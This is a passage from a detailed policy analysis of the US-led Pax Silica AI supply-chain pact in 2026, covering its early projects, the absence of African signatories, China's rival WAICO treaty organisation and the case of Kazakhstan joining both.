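By the end of the summit, 35 "countries and regions" had signed its joint statement, according to the Japanese Foreign Ministry's *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026). Some reports confused these endorsers with the signatories of the declaration. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*, for example, says that the pact itself had grown to 35 countries, but also notes that Bahrain's ambassador endorsed the statement although Bahrain was not a member. Italy also endorsed it a month before signing the declaration, and so did Estonia, according to the Estonian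 Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026).

None of the endorsers named in these accounts is African, but the accounts do not cover the whole list. Even if all 24 signatories of the declaration endorsed the statement, adding Bahrain, Estonia and Italy makes only 27, which leaves eight of the 35 endorsers unidentified. The African endorsements on record came later in the year.

### The projects and how far each has got

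Helberg said in June that he wanted "tangible projects" as well as policy discussions. Bean wrote after the summit that there were few tangible outcomes so far apart from the AI Opportunity Statement, though he thought some of them were notable. Most of the projects announced by then were still plans.

The largest sum is the $250 million for the Pax Silica Fund, which the State Department announced on 26 March. The fund is meant to pay for critical minerals, factories and infrastructure for chip supply chains, and the department hopes that private investors and state investment funds will add to it. For American foreign assistance, Congress first appropriates the money by law, then the department obligates it by signing a grant or contract, and finally the department pays the recipient.

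The announcement came before all of those stages. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) examined public records in November and could not establish how much of the money, if any, Congress had appropriated or the department had obligated or paid out. The Senate Appropriations Committee has called for a State Department strategy that covers Pax Silica, but it did so in an explanatory document, which is not law. The $250 million is therefore best understood as an intention, which a mining company could not yet use as security for a loan.

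A shipment of AI servers may pass through several ports, and customs officers at each one have to decide whether the paperwork is genuine and whether to open the container. PaxPass would verify the cargo, use AI to assess the risk and clear approved shipments faster. Helberg said that PaxPass would begin with valuable AI goods passing through Panama and that the United States would provide $50 million in foreign assistance.

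On 12 August the State Department invited bids to build a cargo-checking system in Panama. Bureaucracy Times calls the system the Silicon Highway, and it is almost certainly PaxPass, or a large part of it, because the place, purpose and amount all match. The system would compare cargo lists, customs declarations and shipping records to find discrepancies. Encrypted records would help show that a shipment was genuine, and officials could focus inspections on riskier cargo.

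Bidding closed on 20 August, eight days after it opened. The department planned up to three awards, each worth no more than $50 million. The official listing gave the estimated total funding as $0, which may have been a clerical error but has not been explained. As of 17 November, Bureaucracy Times had been unable to confirm that anyone had won an award or that work had started.

Even if the pilot succeeded, companies not classified as trusted could face slower clearance than their competitors, and they would need a way to correct mistakes in their records. Customs decisions would remain subject to national law. The State Department told bidders that the $50 million might cover expansion to other countries, so the rules adopted in Panama could affect exporters elsewhere, including in countries that have not signed the declaration.

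The Foundry School is a smaller project with Stanford University, meant to train engineers, entrepreneurs and managers in advanced manufacturing. In June, Helberg said that the State Department would sign a memorandum with Stanford to develop a curriculum, which universities in other Pax Silica economies could then teach. IANS reported that the collaboration would start with a seminar. Bean sees a need for such training and would like to extend it to poorer countries. Sharing a curriculum with them would be cheaper and easier than sharing a refinery or a chip factory.

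US officials can approve a shipment of advanced chips to a foreign data centre but have difficulty checking whether the chips stay there. In February G42, a company in Abu Dhabi in the UAE, proposed to address this with a system that would continuously track where American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. Middle East AI News reported that G42 offered the system as a model for other partner countries. If Washington adopted it, buyers might get licences more easily, but they would have to accept close monitoring of their data centres.

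The pact's plans for land are more ambitious. In June, Helberg announced that the United States and Kazakhstan would set up an "economic security zone" to protect mineral supplies. He hoped for a handful of such zones across the network, where companies from partner countries could invest and produce near one another.

The Philippines has gone furthest with this idea. Its government has agreed to develop an industrial hub at New Clark City, about two hours from Manila, as part of Pax Silica. The site would combine factories with data centres and cover roughly 3,000 football fields, according to Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*. By government estimates, it could use up to 90 million litres of water a day.

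Protesters against the plan gathered outside the US embassy in Manila on 13 August, and Maxwell reported that tens of thousands of people were demonstrating by mid-November. More than 70 organisations have formed the Network Opposed to Pax Silica. Farmers, students and activists say that the hub would strain limited supplies of water and electricity and displace hundreds of Ayta, an Indigenous people. The displacement figure comes from the hub's opponents, but farmers have good reason to worry about water, given the government's own estimate of how much would be used.

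The declaration sets no standards for water use, land rights or consultation with residents, so those decisions fall to the Philippine government. The government hopes to attract investment, and strict conditions could deter companies that can build elsewhere. Rich cities are wary of data centres too. San Francisco and Oakland paused approvals of new ones in October, and Oakland later extended its pause through October 2027.

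## Why no African government was among the 24

South Africa had probably never received an invitation. In August 2026 TechCentral asked its communications minister, Solly Malatsi, which department was responsible and whether the cabinet had discussed the pact. He replied that "should we be approached", the government would consider the request at the appropriate level. He would not confirm that anyone had contacted Pretoria. His wording implies that nobody had, but he might not have known about an informal approach to the foreign or trade ministry.

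The public record is even thinner for the rest of the continent. It does not show that the United States invited any other African government before August, or that any applied or declined. In practice, a government needs an American invitation to sign, so the absence of African governments may reflect Washington's choice, their own, or both. Outsiders cannot tell whether a government privately declined or was never invited.

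A few African governments might have accepted an invitation, since some had already signed a non-binding American text on technology. In April 2022 the United States and about 60 other countries signed a political commitment to internet rules based on democratic values. Kenya, Niger and Cabo Verde signed it, but South Africa did not, according to TechCentral's *SA not among 60 nations signing US-led pledge to support democratic Internet* (2022). Soldiers have since overthrown the government that signed for Niger.

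Chance is unlikely to explain Africa's absence from the published lists of signatories, because Africa has more than a quarter of the world's countries and every other inhabited continent has at least one signatory. Many large countries elsewhere are also missing, including Brazil, Indonesia and Mexico.

### Industry, minerals and capital

African countries make very little of the technology the pact covers. The continent has about 1% of the world's data-centre capacity, and most of that runs existing AI models rather than training new ones, according to *Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?* (2026) from the South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA), a think tank in Johannesburg. No African company has a position like TSMC's in chips or ASML's in chipmaking machines.

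This would have been a good explanation in December 2025, when Australia was the only founder that Washington valued mainly for its minerals. It became much weaker in June, when Kazakhstan, Argentina and Chile joined largely for their minerals and Panama for its canal.

Paraguay became the 26th signatory on 23 October by offering minerals and hydroelectric power. IANS's *Paraguay joins US-led AI infrastructure pact* (2026) pointed out that the State Department's announcement did not name a mine, a data centre or a participating American company, and gave no investment figure or construction schedule. Several African governments with ore and large dams could have made a similar offer.

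Having a technology industry did not guarantee an invitation either. Ang noted that Washington left out Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam at the start despite growing trade with all three.

Africa has large mineral reserves, including about 55% of the world's cobalt, 38% of its manganese, 62% of its chromium, 80% of its platinum and 25% of its natural graphite. These figures come from *Africa at the Core of Critical Minerals* (2025), a paper by B20 South Africa, the business forum attached to South Africa's presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

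A narrower version of the argument is that Africa has ore but few refineries, which could matter because the declaration covers refining but not mining. The Carnegie Endowment calculated that China refines more copper than the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and Zambia combined, even though those two countries have about two and a half times China's reserves. But if a plan to refine more at home was enough for Kazakhstan, it should have been enough for an African producer too.

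Money may have mattered too. When Norway signed, Helberg said it had the world's largest sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) and that this capital was important in combination with its mineral reserves, GovConExec reported. Qatar and the UAE also have very large funds, and no African government has one on that scale. But neither do Costa Rica or Paraguay, which are both among the 24. The lack of industry and capital probably made African countries less attractive to Washington, but it did not make them ineligible.

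### Minerals by bilateral agreement

Washington could get access to African minerals without the pact. It signed partnership agreements with the DRC and Rwanda in December 2025, the same month as the first Pax Silica summit. On 4 February 2026 it hosted the Critical Minerals Ministerial, an invitation-only meeting of ministers from more than 50 countries. A State Department fact sheet reprinted by allAfrica (2026) lists delegations from Angola, the DRC, Guinea, Kenya, Morocco, Sierra Leone and Zambia, but not South Africa.

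The main American agreements and negotiations on African minerals are as follows.

| Country | Form and date | Main terms | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC | Strategic partnership agreement, December 2025 | Priority access for American companies to cobalt, copper and lithium; changes to Congolese law | Joint committee has met; Congolese lawyers went to court in January 2026 |
| Rwanda | Partnership agreement, December 2025 | Access to minerals, alongside a peace deal with the DRC | Washington sanctioned Rwanda's defence ministry in October 2026 |
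| Guinea | Memorandum of understanding, February 2026 | Groundwork for cooperation on prices, investment and finance | Signed |
| Morocco | Memorandum of understanding, February 2026 | Groundwork for cooperation on prices, investment and finance | Signed |
| Kenya | Under negotiation | Investment in rare earths and other minerals, with processing in Kenya | Close to agreement in June 2026 |

The Congolese agreement requires far more of its signatory than the Pax Silica Declaration does. According to SALO's *The New Scramble for Critical Minerals* (2026), the government must amend its mining laws, its tax policies and possibly its constitution within twelve months, which puts the deadline in December 2026. In January a group of lawyers and human rights defenders asked the Constitutional Court to intervene. They argue that an agreement with such effects on national law needed approval by parliament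 or a referendum before anyone signed it.

Jean-Claude Mputu speaks for the Congolese coalition Le Congo n'est pas à vendre ("Congo is not for sale"). He told Mongabay (*Scrutiny grows over DRC-US minerals deal*, 2026) that neither parliament nor the public took part in the talks, and that the agreements contained no promises on human rights. In his view, the government gave away its minerals in exchange for American protection. That protection had not brought peace by February. M23, an armed group that Washington says Rwanda supports, still held territory in the east and claimed responsibility for drone attacks on Kisangani airport.

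The agreement has attracted commercial interest, however. On 3 February the mining company Glencore signed a memorandum with an American-backed investment group, the Orion Critical Mineral Consortium, about possibly selling it some Congolese assets. A US government development bank has put $600 million into the consortium, which invests worldwide. That is more than twice what the State Department hopes to put into the Pax Silica Fund. Zawya's *US scrambles for African minerals, aims to clean scam of conflict sourcing* reported that the two governments have also held the first meeting of the committee that oversees their agreement.

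Rwanda's experience shows how little security such an agreement can provide. Less than eleven months after the signing, the United States imposed sanctions on Rwanda's defence ministry for supporting M23. A few days later it announced that Rwanda would lose its American trade preferences.

Kenya wants its minerals processed at home. Its president, William Ruto, told a summit in Nairobi that Africa must not repeat its history of exporting raw materials, according to Mongabay's *Kenya’s Ruto rejects raw mineral export future for Africa* (2026). *Kenya, US Advance Critical Minerals Partnership* (2026) reported that by June 2026 he and Trump had discussed a deal that could open up deposits worth over $60 billion, and that the two sides were close to agreement.

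These agreements fit the supply chain that Helberg described in January, in which ore leaves Africa for refineries in places such as South Korea. African countries could supply that ore without signing anything about chips or data centres. African governments also routinely make separate deals. APRI, a think tank on African policy, lists at least six bilateral minerals agreements each for South Africa, Zambia and the DRC in its inventory, *Mapping Africa’s Green Mineral Partnerships*.

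A country with a bilateral agreement can still join the pact. The fact sheet names ten countries that had just signed minerals agreements with the United States. Four of them (Argentina, Paraguay, the Philippines and the UAE) have also signed the Pax Silica Declaration. Kazakhstan joined after an American agency began exploring lending up to $700 million for tungsten production there.

Washington has also included African countries in groups before. The DRC was one of three African members of the earlier Minerals Security Partnership (Khan 2025, *U.S. Africa Energy Forum Remarks*). The bilateral deals therefore explain why Washington could do without African signatories, but not why it chose Paraguay over Guinea or Morocco.

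### Chinese suppliers and lenders

Chinese companies have built much of Africa's digital infrastructure. Huawei has signed more than 70 agreements to provide cloud computing or online government services in 41 countries, and sub-Saharan Africa accounts for 36% of them, more than any other region. Chinese state banks have also lent heavily for African railways, ports and power stations. A government that owes money to Beijing and runs its ministries on Huawei's servers might hesitate to sign a text that many readers consider anti-Chinese. Washington might also be reluctant to trust such a government with sensitive technology.

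But several signatories also have close ties to China. China is the largest trading partner of both Australia and Chile. Kazakhstan borders China and joined China's new AI organisation. Helberg said in January that good relations with Beijing would probably not keep a mineral producer out of Pax Silica, and Kazakhstan's accession five months later supported this.

Chinese influence can also make Washington more interested in an African country. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters on the day of the February ministerial that the supply of critical minerals was "heavily concentrated in the hands of one country", and American officials were courting the DRC partly to change that. The DRC, Guinea and Morocco all signed minerals agreements with the United States without first breaking with China.

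About ten African governments helped to found WAICO, China's rival organisation. Their membership cannot explain why no African government was in the June group, because WAICO did not exist until 16 July, but it could well be an obstacle to joining later.

Chinese pressure may have played some part, but there is no public evidence that Beijing asked any African government to stay out, or that any refused to join for fear of the consequences.

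### Washington and Pretoria

Relations between the United States and South Africa are at their worst since apartheid ended, according to Naharnet's *Why the Trump administration has barred South Africa from the G20 summit* (2026). Early in his second term, Trump issued an executive order accusing the South African government of discriminating against the country's white minority and seizing their land. He later repeated a baseless claim that white farmers were facing genocide. The land law he objects to allows the government to expropriate land without compensation in rare circumstances. It does not mention race, and the government has not used it to take any land.

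The dispute is also about foreign policy. South Africa has brought a case at the International Court of Justice accusing Israel, a founding signatory of Pax Silica, of genocide in Gaza, which Israel denies. The United States also objects to South Africa's ties with Iran. It expelled the South African ambassador in 2025.

Later that year Trump boycotted the G20 summit in Johannesburg. The United States was due to take over the G20 presidency and proposed sending a local embassy official to the handover ceremony. South Africa refused to have its president, Cyril Ramaphosa, hand over to someone so junior. The handover took place afterwards at the foreign ministry (DIRCO), according to the ministry's own account, *President Ramaphosa notes US statement on South Africa’s G20 participation* (2025).

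Trump responded by announcing that South Africa would not be invited to the 2026 G20 summit in Florida. He wrote that it was "not a country worthy of Membership anywhere" (Fortune, 2025). The Institute for Security Studies, an African think tank, called the exclusion an unprecedented breach of G20 protocol, because members are supposed to decide on membership by consensus. Just over two weeks after Trump's announcement, Helberg convened the first Pax Silica summit.

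Neither side has changed its position much since. In October 2026 the United States left South Africa out of a meeting of G20 foreign ministers in Atlanta. The new South African ambassador, Roelf Meyer, said his government had moved on and was already talking to Britain, the next G20 host, according to Daily Maverick's *SA Has Moved On From Trump's G20 Summit Snub* (2026). Germany's chancellor asked Washington to invite South Africa to the summit in Florida. In early December, a week before the summit, the administration was still refusing to admit Ramaphosa or his officials.

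Trade relations have also deteriorated, though not every American measure singles out South Africa. On 24 July Washington imposed a 12.5% tariff on many South African goods because, it said, the country does not block imports made with forced labour. The same decision covered 60 economies, with 41, including South Africa, facing the 12.5% rate and the other 19 facing 10%, according to SAnews' *SA to continue engagement with US on tariffs* (2026). Fabricius (2026) argued in *SA unlikely to reverse Trump’s new 12.5% US tariff* that forced labour was not the real concern and that the administration needed a firmer legal basis for its tariffs. Critical minerals and platinum-group metals are exempt, so Washington evidently still wants to buy them from South Africa.

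The decision on trade preferences was more political. The African Growth and Opportunity Act (AGOA) lets more than 30 African countries export some goods to the United States duty-free. It runs until the end of 2028, but Washington reviews each country's eligibility every year, according to eNCA's *Trump terminates South Africa from AGOA* (2026). On 2 November the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) announced that South Africa and Rwanda would lose their preferences on 1 January 2027. USTR presented this as Trump's decision and said he had notified Congress and both governments (*Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on President Trump’s Intent*, 2026).

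Washington had asked South Africa to make crime against farmers a priority, exempt American companies from its affirmative-action rules and repeal the land law, according to Gumede and Imray (2026) in *Trump administration will cut South Africa and Rwanda from the AGOA*. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, said the country would not "surrender its sovereignty" to such demands. Trump also complained to Ramaphosa about South Africa's cooperation with "governments of concern", as Boechat (2026) reported in *U.S. Administration Drops South Africa & Rwanda from AGOA Trade Program*.

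The economic damage from losing AGOA preferences may be modest overall, though individual exporters could still lose a lot. The government said in SAnews' *SA-US trade continues despite withdrawal of AGOA benefits* (2026) that about 10% of South Africa's exports to the United States used the preferences in 2025, while 89% entered under normal trade rules. South Africa wants to export more to China and India, but a surge in cheap Chinese imports has already angered its manufacturers, according to Gonzalez (2026) in *South Africa fears end of US trade deal amid growing rift*.

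This dispute is very likely the main reason Washington did not approach South Africa, although no American official has publicly linked it to Pax Silica. Helberg said from the beginning that partners had to share American geopolitical priorities, and his government was repeatedly excluding South Africa from meetings. Italy joined despite a quarrel with Trump, but that was a recent row between two leaders and much easier to repair.

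South Africa might have declined to join anyway. It stayed out of the 2022 internet declaration, when the United States had a different president and relations were better. In February 2026 its minerals minister, Gwede Mantashe, clashed with his Congolese counterpart at a mining conference over the DRC's agreement with the United States, according to e-mc2.gr's *Trump tariffs to reshape Africa’s critical minerals outlook*.

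This dispute cannot explain why the whole continent was absent. AGOA eligibility is a rough test of a country's relations with Washington, because its conditions include not working against American foreign policy interests. More than 30 African governments met those conditions in 2026, and none of them was among the 24. Passing the annual review does not make a country a close partner, but it shows that Washington had no serious dispute with most of the continent.

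Neglect is a likelier political explanation than hostility. Creamer Media's *Trump’s Board of Peace would further marginalise sub-Saharan Africa* (2026) reports that Priyal Singh of the Institute for Security Studies considered the region "completely marginalised" in the Board of Peace, another Trump-led body, and did not think any government there had been invited. This is only a parallel, but it fits Washington's approach to minerals. Washington had a separate way to get them and probably saw little else in Africa that it needed for AI. Neglect is the best-supported explanation for countries other than South Africa, although only the State Department's internal records could confirm it.

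### What analysts think Africa is missing

Some commentators see the absence as part of a wider problem. Modern Diplomacy's *The AI Revolution Is Reshaping the World* (2026) reports that African countries attend AI summits inconsistently and that a few English-speaking states often represent the whole continent. Governments absent from these meetings cannot influence the rules or hear early about planned investments. Van Rooyen reasons similarly in TechCentral when warning about lost capital and chip allocations.

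SAIIA's analysis gives reason to doubt that signing the Pax Silica Declaration would help African countries much. It argues that whoever owns the machines sets the terms for everyone else. An African country can adopt a data-protection law and a national AI strategy and still depend on foreign companies for its models and computing power, so its sovereignty is "rented". Signing would not change who owns the machines. SAIIA would prefer that African countries pool resources with the other members of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China and India. That could give them more computing power than any of them could afford alone. But China has by far the most to contribute, so the smaller members could come to depend on it instead, unless they got a share of the ownership.

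Competition between the United States and China may also make it worthwhile to wait. Both seek influence over Africa's AI development and offer different kinds of help, as Okolo (2026) describes in *Strategic Geopolitical Competition and Africa’s AI Future*. A government that has not committed itself can compare their offers. Waiting works best for countries with something both sides want, such as the DRC with its cobalt, and much less well for small countries without important minerals.

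For a mineral producer, the value of joining depends mostly on whether it would bring refineries, which the declaration does not promise. A Kenyan agreement that required processing in Kenya would therefore be worth more to Ruto than signing the declaration. He could also try for both, as Kazakhstan did.

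## July and August 2026: China's rival organisation and the American draft letter

On 16 July 2026, three weeks after the second Pax Silica summit, representatives of 29 countries, ten of them African, met in Shanghai and signed China's agreement to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). President Xi Jinping announced the organisation the next day at an AI conference in the city. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he called it a major move to answer the call of the Global South, a common name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

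Premier Li Qiang had proposed the organisation at the same conference a year earlier but gave little detail about how it would work. In May 2026, Basu wrote in *China's Pivot on Global AI* that developing countries had still not backed the new institutions Beijing was proposing, but dozens of them had signed up by the end of July.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, attended the signing and spoke at the conference. He called WAICO a "natural development" of an AI governance initiative that Xi had launched in 2023, and argued that a handful of countries or companies should not govern AI. His presence gave the organisation some standing, but WAICO is not a UN body.

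### What the agreement creates

WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation founded by treaty and headquartered in Shanghai. Its aims are to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, and to keep the technology's development "beneficial, safe and fair", according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The founding agreement refers to the purposes of the UN Charter.

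A Council of member states makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can set up working groups and admit non-member states and other intergovernmental organisations as observers. The most detailed description of the planned work comes from SESEC, a European project that follows technical standards in China. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists three priorities. The first is to help developing countries build their own AI skills through training, joint research and policy exchanges. The second is to match countries that need AI technology with suppliers, and the third is to support the UN's work on AI and development.

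A Council meeting is valid only if at least two-thirds of the members attend, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean. Members must try to reach consensus, but if every effort fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. Magliveras calculates that with 29 members, 13 votes could carry a decision. Rounding up at each step gives 14, since 20 members would have to attend and 14 of those would have to agree. Either way, fewer than half of the members could decide for all of them. The rule as Magliveras describes it does not give China, the host, a veto, so on paper the other members could outvote it.

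The agreement enters into force once three countries have ratified it under their national procedures. WAICO could therefore begin with three members, and two of them would be enough for a valid meeting. Magliveras expects the Council's rules of procedure to settle much of what the agreement leaves open. Governments that ratify early could write those rules, and later members would have to accept them or find the votes to change them.

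China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November, Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported. Three days later the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that China was the first to ratify and that work on setting up the organisation was continuing, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). He did not mention a second ratification. Until two more countries ratify, the "founding members" are strictly speaking only signatories of a treaty that is not yet in force. International law requires little of them until then beyond not defeating the treaty's purpose.

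It is less clear what membership will require once the treaty is in force. The Chinese ministry and SESEC describe the organisation's aims, bodies and planned activities, but neither mentions a duty to buy Chinese technology, adopt Chinese standards or stay out of other groups. They also do not explain who will pay for the organisation, or whether a Council decision binds a member that voted against it. Compulsory contributions or binding decisions could make membership a heavy commitment, especially for a small country with few diplomats to send to Shanghai.

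### The members, including 13 in Africa

Eight more countries signed two weeks after the ceremony. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) gives the dates. The table follows SESEC's list, which counts Russia as Asian and Georgia as European.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Republic of the Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
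| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica (30 July) |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

That makes 37 founding members. By November Guo counted 38 but did not name the extra one, so the African total may be 14. SESEC cites an estimate by a Chinese government-linked centre that the 37 cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. China alone has more than a third of those people.

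The Congo in the table is the Republic of the Congo (Brazzaville). The much larger Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), the world's largest tantalum producer, is not on the list. It has a minerals agreement with Washington, as do Guinea, Morocco and Rwanda, which are also missing. Kenya, by contrast, signed in Shanghai a month after coming close to its own minerals deal with the United States. African governments therefore did not move towards China as a group, and most of the continent's 54 countries were in neither organisation.

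Zambia had worked with China on AI before. The two countries jointly chair a group of 80 countries and UN bodies that promotes AI training and skills in developing countries. Basu traces a Chinese-sponsored UN resolution of 2024 to that group. South African ministers explained their country's own reasons in August.

For some of the others, joining has so far involved little more than signing. Ethiopia's innovation minister, Belete Molla, signed in person, and his ministry presented membership as proof of a growing commitment to AI (Addamah, *Ethiopia Joins World AI Cooperation Organization as Founding Member*, 2026). The Chinese embassy in Lesotho published a note of congratulations. Lesotho Tribune's *Lesotho joins WAICO as founding member* (2026) found that nobody had announced a project involving the country and that its government had issued no statement on next steps.

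### WAICO and Pax Silica side by side

The two initiatives are often described as rivals, but they differ in almost every respect apart from having a superpower in charge.

| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Founding text | Non-binding declaration | Treaty that members have to ratify |
| Leading country | United States | China |
| Permanent bodies | None | Council and Secretariat in Shanghai |
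| Subject | The AI supply chain and economic security | AI skills, industrial cooperation and global governance |
| How a country joins | By American invitation, in practice | Open to any state |
| How members take decisions | No set procedure | Consensus or, failing that, a two-thirds vote |
| What members can expect | Efforts to provide access to technology; shared investment opportunities | Training, joint research, introductions to suppliers |
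| Signatories in August 2026 | 25, none of them African | 37, including 13 African countries |

SESEC compares WAICO with the Global Partnership on AI, a forum linked to the OECD, and calls WAICO a counterpart oriented towards developing countries. WAICO is closer to the Global Partnership than to Pax Silica, because the first two deal mainly with how governments should use and govern AI, while Pax Silica deals with who makes the parts AI needs. WAICO overlaps most clearly with Pax Silica in its plan to match buyers with suppliers. Few WAICO members make advanced AI technology, so many of the suppliers would probably be Chinese.

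The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* contrasts Washington's offer of investment and shared controls with Beijing's offer of models to download. Anyone can already download China's open-weight models, so access to them is a weak reason to join WAICO. Membership would be worth having if it brought things that are harder to get, such as trained engineers or time on a powerful computer. Basu expects China to use WAICO to expand its network of AI cooperation centres, which help build infrastructure and train people. China already has one for the BRICS countries in Shanghai and another with Laos. Kenya or Senegal might well benefit from such a centre, but there is no public list of WAICO projects yet to compare with the American ones, which were themselves mostly plans.

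Access to Chinese models is not guaranteed either. Reuters reported in July that Beijing was considering restricting foreign access to some of its leading models. A country that joined WAICO for open technology would face a milder version of the problem America's partners faced in June, when Washington cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models.

China has modest formal power in WAICO but will have a lot of informal power, because it proposed the organisation, provides the headquarters and has by far the most AI technology to share. Basu thinks Beijing will use WAICO first to build agreement among developing countries and then to coordinate their positions at the UN, where it wants rules that favour state control. He also warns that China's language models might censor topics such as the right to protest wherever people use them. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will be truly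 pluralist or lead its members to adopt Chinese standards.

Basu notes that developing countries have used Chinese products selectively for years without accepting Chinese views on internet control wholesale, and that many also see value in human rights safeguards. This is a reason to doubt the stronger version of his argument. Brazil or South Africa could vote with China on training programmes and against it on censorship. Smaller members may feel less free to do the same if they come to rely heavily on Chinese equipment.

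### "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing"

On 14 August Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter telling governments to choose between the two sides. The report, which The Jerusalem Post carried, relied on the draft and on an American official who spoke anonymously. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not find out when the department planned to send it or whether officials might still change it. The department refused to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents".

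The letter was addressed to the 35 endorsers of the AI Opportunity Statement from the June summit. Endorsers outside Pax Silica, such as Bahrain, had no membership to lose, so for them the letter would have been a warning about their chances of joining. The Next Web asked whether any European government would receive one. Germany, Italy and Estonia had all endorsed the statement, so they would have received the letter if the department used the full list. No African government is known to have been among the addressees, although eight of the 35 remain unidentified.

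The draft letter told governments to "choose deliberately". It described signing the Pax Silica Declaration as "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment", and said a signatory could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations clashed with American ones. The letter did not name China or WAICO, but the anonymous official did, and told Reuters that "you can't have it both ways". The threatened consequence was exclusion from the American-led coalition.

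bne IntelliNews' *Washington may force Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China AI alliances* (2026) relayed several criticisms from another outlet, Tech Times. The draft did not define a conflicting commitment, set a deadline or create a way of deciding who had broken the rule. A government that received it would have had to guess whether sending an observer to a WAICO working group counted, or whether only full membership did.

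China's embassy in Washington replied that it opposed politicising trade and technology. "Such actions will only stifle global AI advances and serve no one's interests", a spokesperson said. In November Guo added that China would welcome more countries into WAICO. Neither asked any government to leave Pax Silica. In effect, Beijing's public position is that countries may choose their own partners and have more than one. This suits China, because every Pax Silica signatory that also joins WAICO makes the American group look less exclusive. The position is also less generous than it sounds, because China has used its hold on critical minerals to retaliate in its tariff dispute with the United States.

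Rui Ma, an analyst of Chinese technology, argued within hours of the report that the letter might do Washington more harm than good. In her view, the rest of the world was watching one side use supply chains as a weapon while the other promoted open technology. That is too kind to Beijing, which has restricted exports of gallium. Her other point, that alliances are not permanent and incentives change, is harder to dismiss. A government that gave up Chinese partners in August 2026 would have had to trust that the next administration in Washington would still want the bargain.

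It is not publicly known whether the State Department sent the letter, in its original form or a softer one. What happened to Kazakhstan is therefore the best evidence of whether Washington acted on it.

### Kazakhstan as the test case

Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both groups, which Reuters reported had alarmed Washington. Its minister Zhaslan Madiyev signed both texts, three weeks apart. At the Shanghai conference, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev sat beside Xi and spoke second, before the UN Secretary-General. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* points out that diplomats settle seating and speaking order in advance, so China evidently wanted to show how much it valued him. Tokayev opened his speech in Mandarin, argued that no country should remain only a consumer of AI, and said WAICO could become a leading international institution.

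Kazakhstan's two signatures were consistent with what it calls its multi-vector foreign policy of keeping good relations with all the major powers without relying too heavily on any of them. The country lies between Russia and China and trades heavily with both. Oil makes up about half of its exports, and the government hopes AI will become an export industry too.

That plan depends on American hardware. Both of Kazakhstan's national supercomputers run on Nvidia's H200 chips, and the first was delayed while the country waited for an American export licence. In June 2026 the government and the telecoms company Kazakhtelecom signed framework agreements with Firebird, an American developer, for a group of data centres at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining city. Madiyev says the site will have 100,000 Nvidia processors, at a planned cost of $10 billion. Two leading Kazakh-language models are also built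 on models published by the American company Meta. China supplies parts of several other layers.

Exclusion from Pax Silica would not by itself stop any of this, because the declaration does not grant licences or money. But the officials who decided to exclude Kazakhstan could also delay its chips. bne IntelliNews notes that AI processors need replacing every few years, so a buyer has to keep going back to Washington for approval. It cites G42, the Abu Dhabi company, which removed Huawei equipment as it moved closer to the United States. Washington had this power before Pax Silica existed, since the licence that held up the first supercomputer was pending in late 2024.

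Kazakhstan has some leverage too, because Washington wanted it in the pact largely for its critical minerals. Expelling it would damage the supply chain that the pact is meant to secure, and could leave China as the obvious buyer of its minerals. Washington would lose much less by punishing a country with no minerals.

As of 22 October, RUSI still counted Kazakhstan among the declaration's 25 signatories and as the only one that was also in WAICO. When Paraguay signed the next day, reports called it the 26th, which suggests that Washington had not removed anyone. China's count of WAICO's founding members rose between August and November, so there is no sign that anyone left WAICO either. On 2 October, seven weeks after the leak, Kazakhtelecom and Firebird's Kazakh company were among the parties to an initial agreement to build a data centre. Such an agreement comes long before any delivery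 of chips, but an American developer apparently did not expect its customer to be cut off.

By early December there was no public evidence that Kazakhstan had left either group or that Washington had penalised it. The threat may have been a bluff, or officials may have been pressing Kazakhstan in private. *Pax Silica или WAICO*, an article by Radio Azattyq, the Kazakh service of an American-funded broadcaster, said the country was reportedly being asked to decide. Kazakhstan could avoid the choice for some time by delaying ratification of the WAICO agreement. It could then truthfully tell Washington that it was not yet a member, and attribute the delay to a busy parliament when dealing with Beijing.

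### Pressure on Southeast Asia

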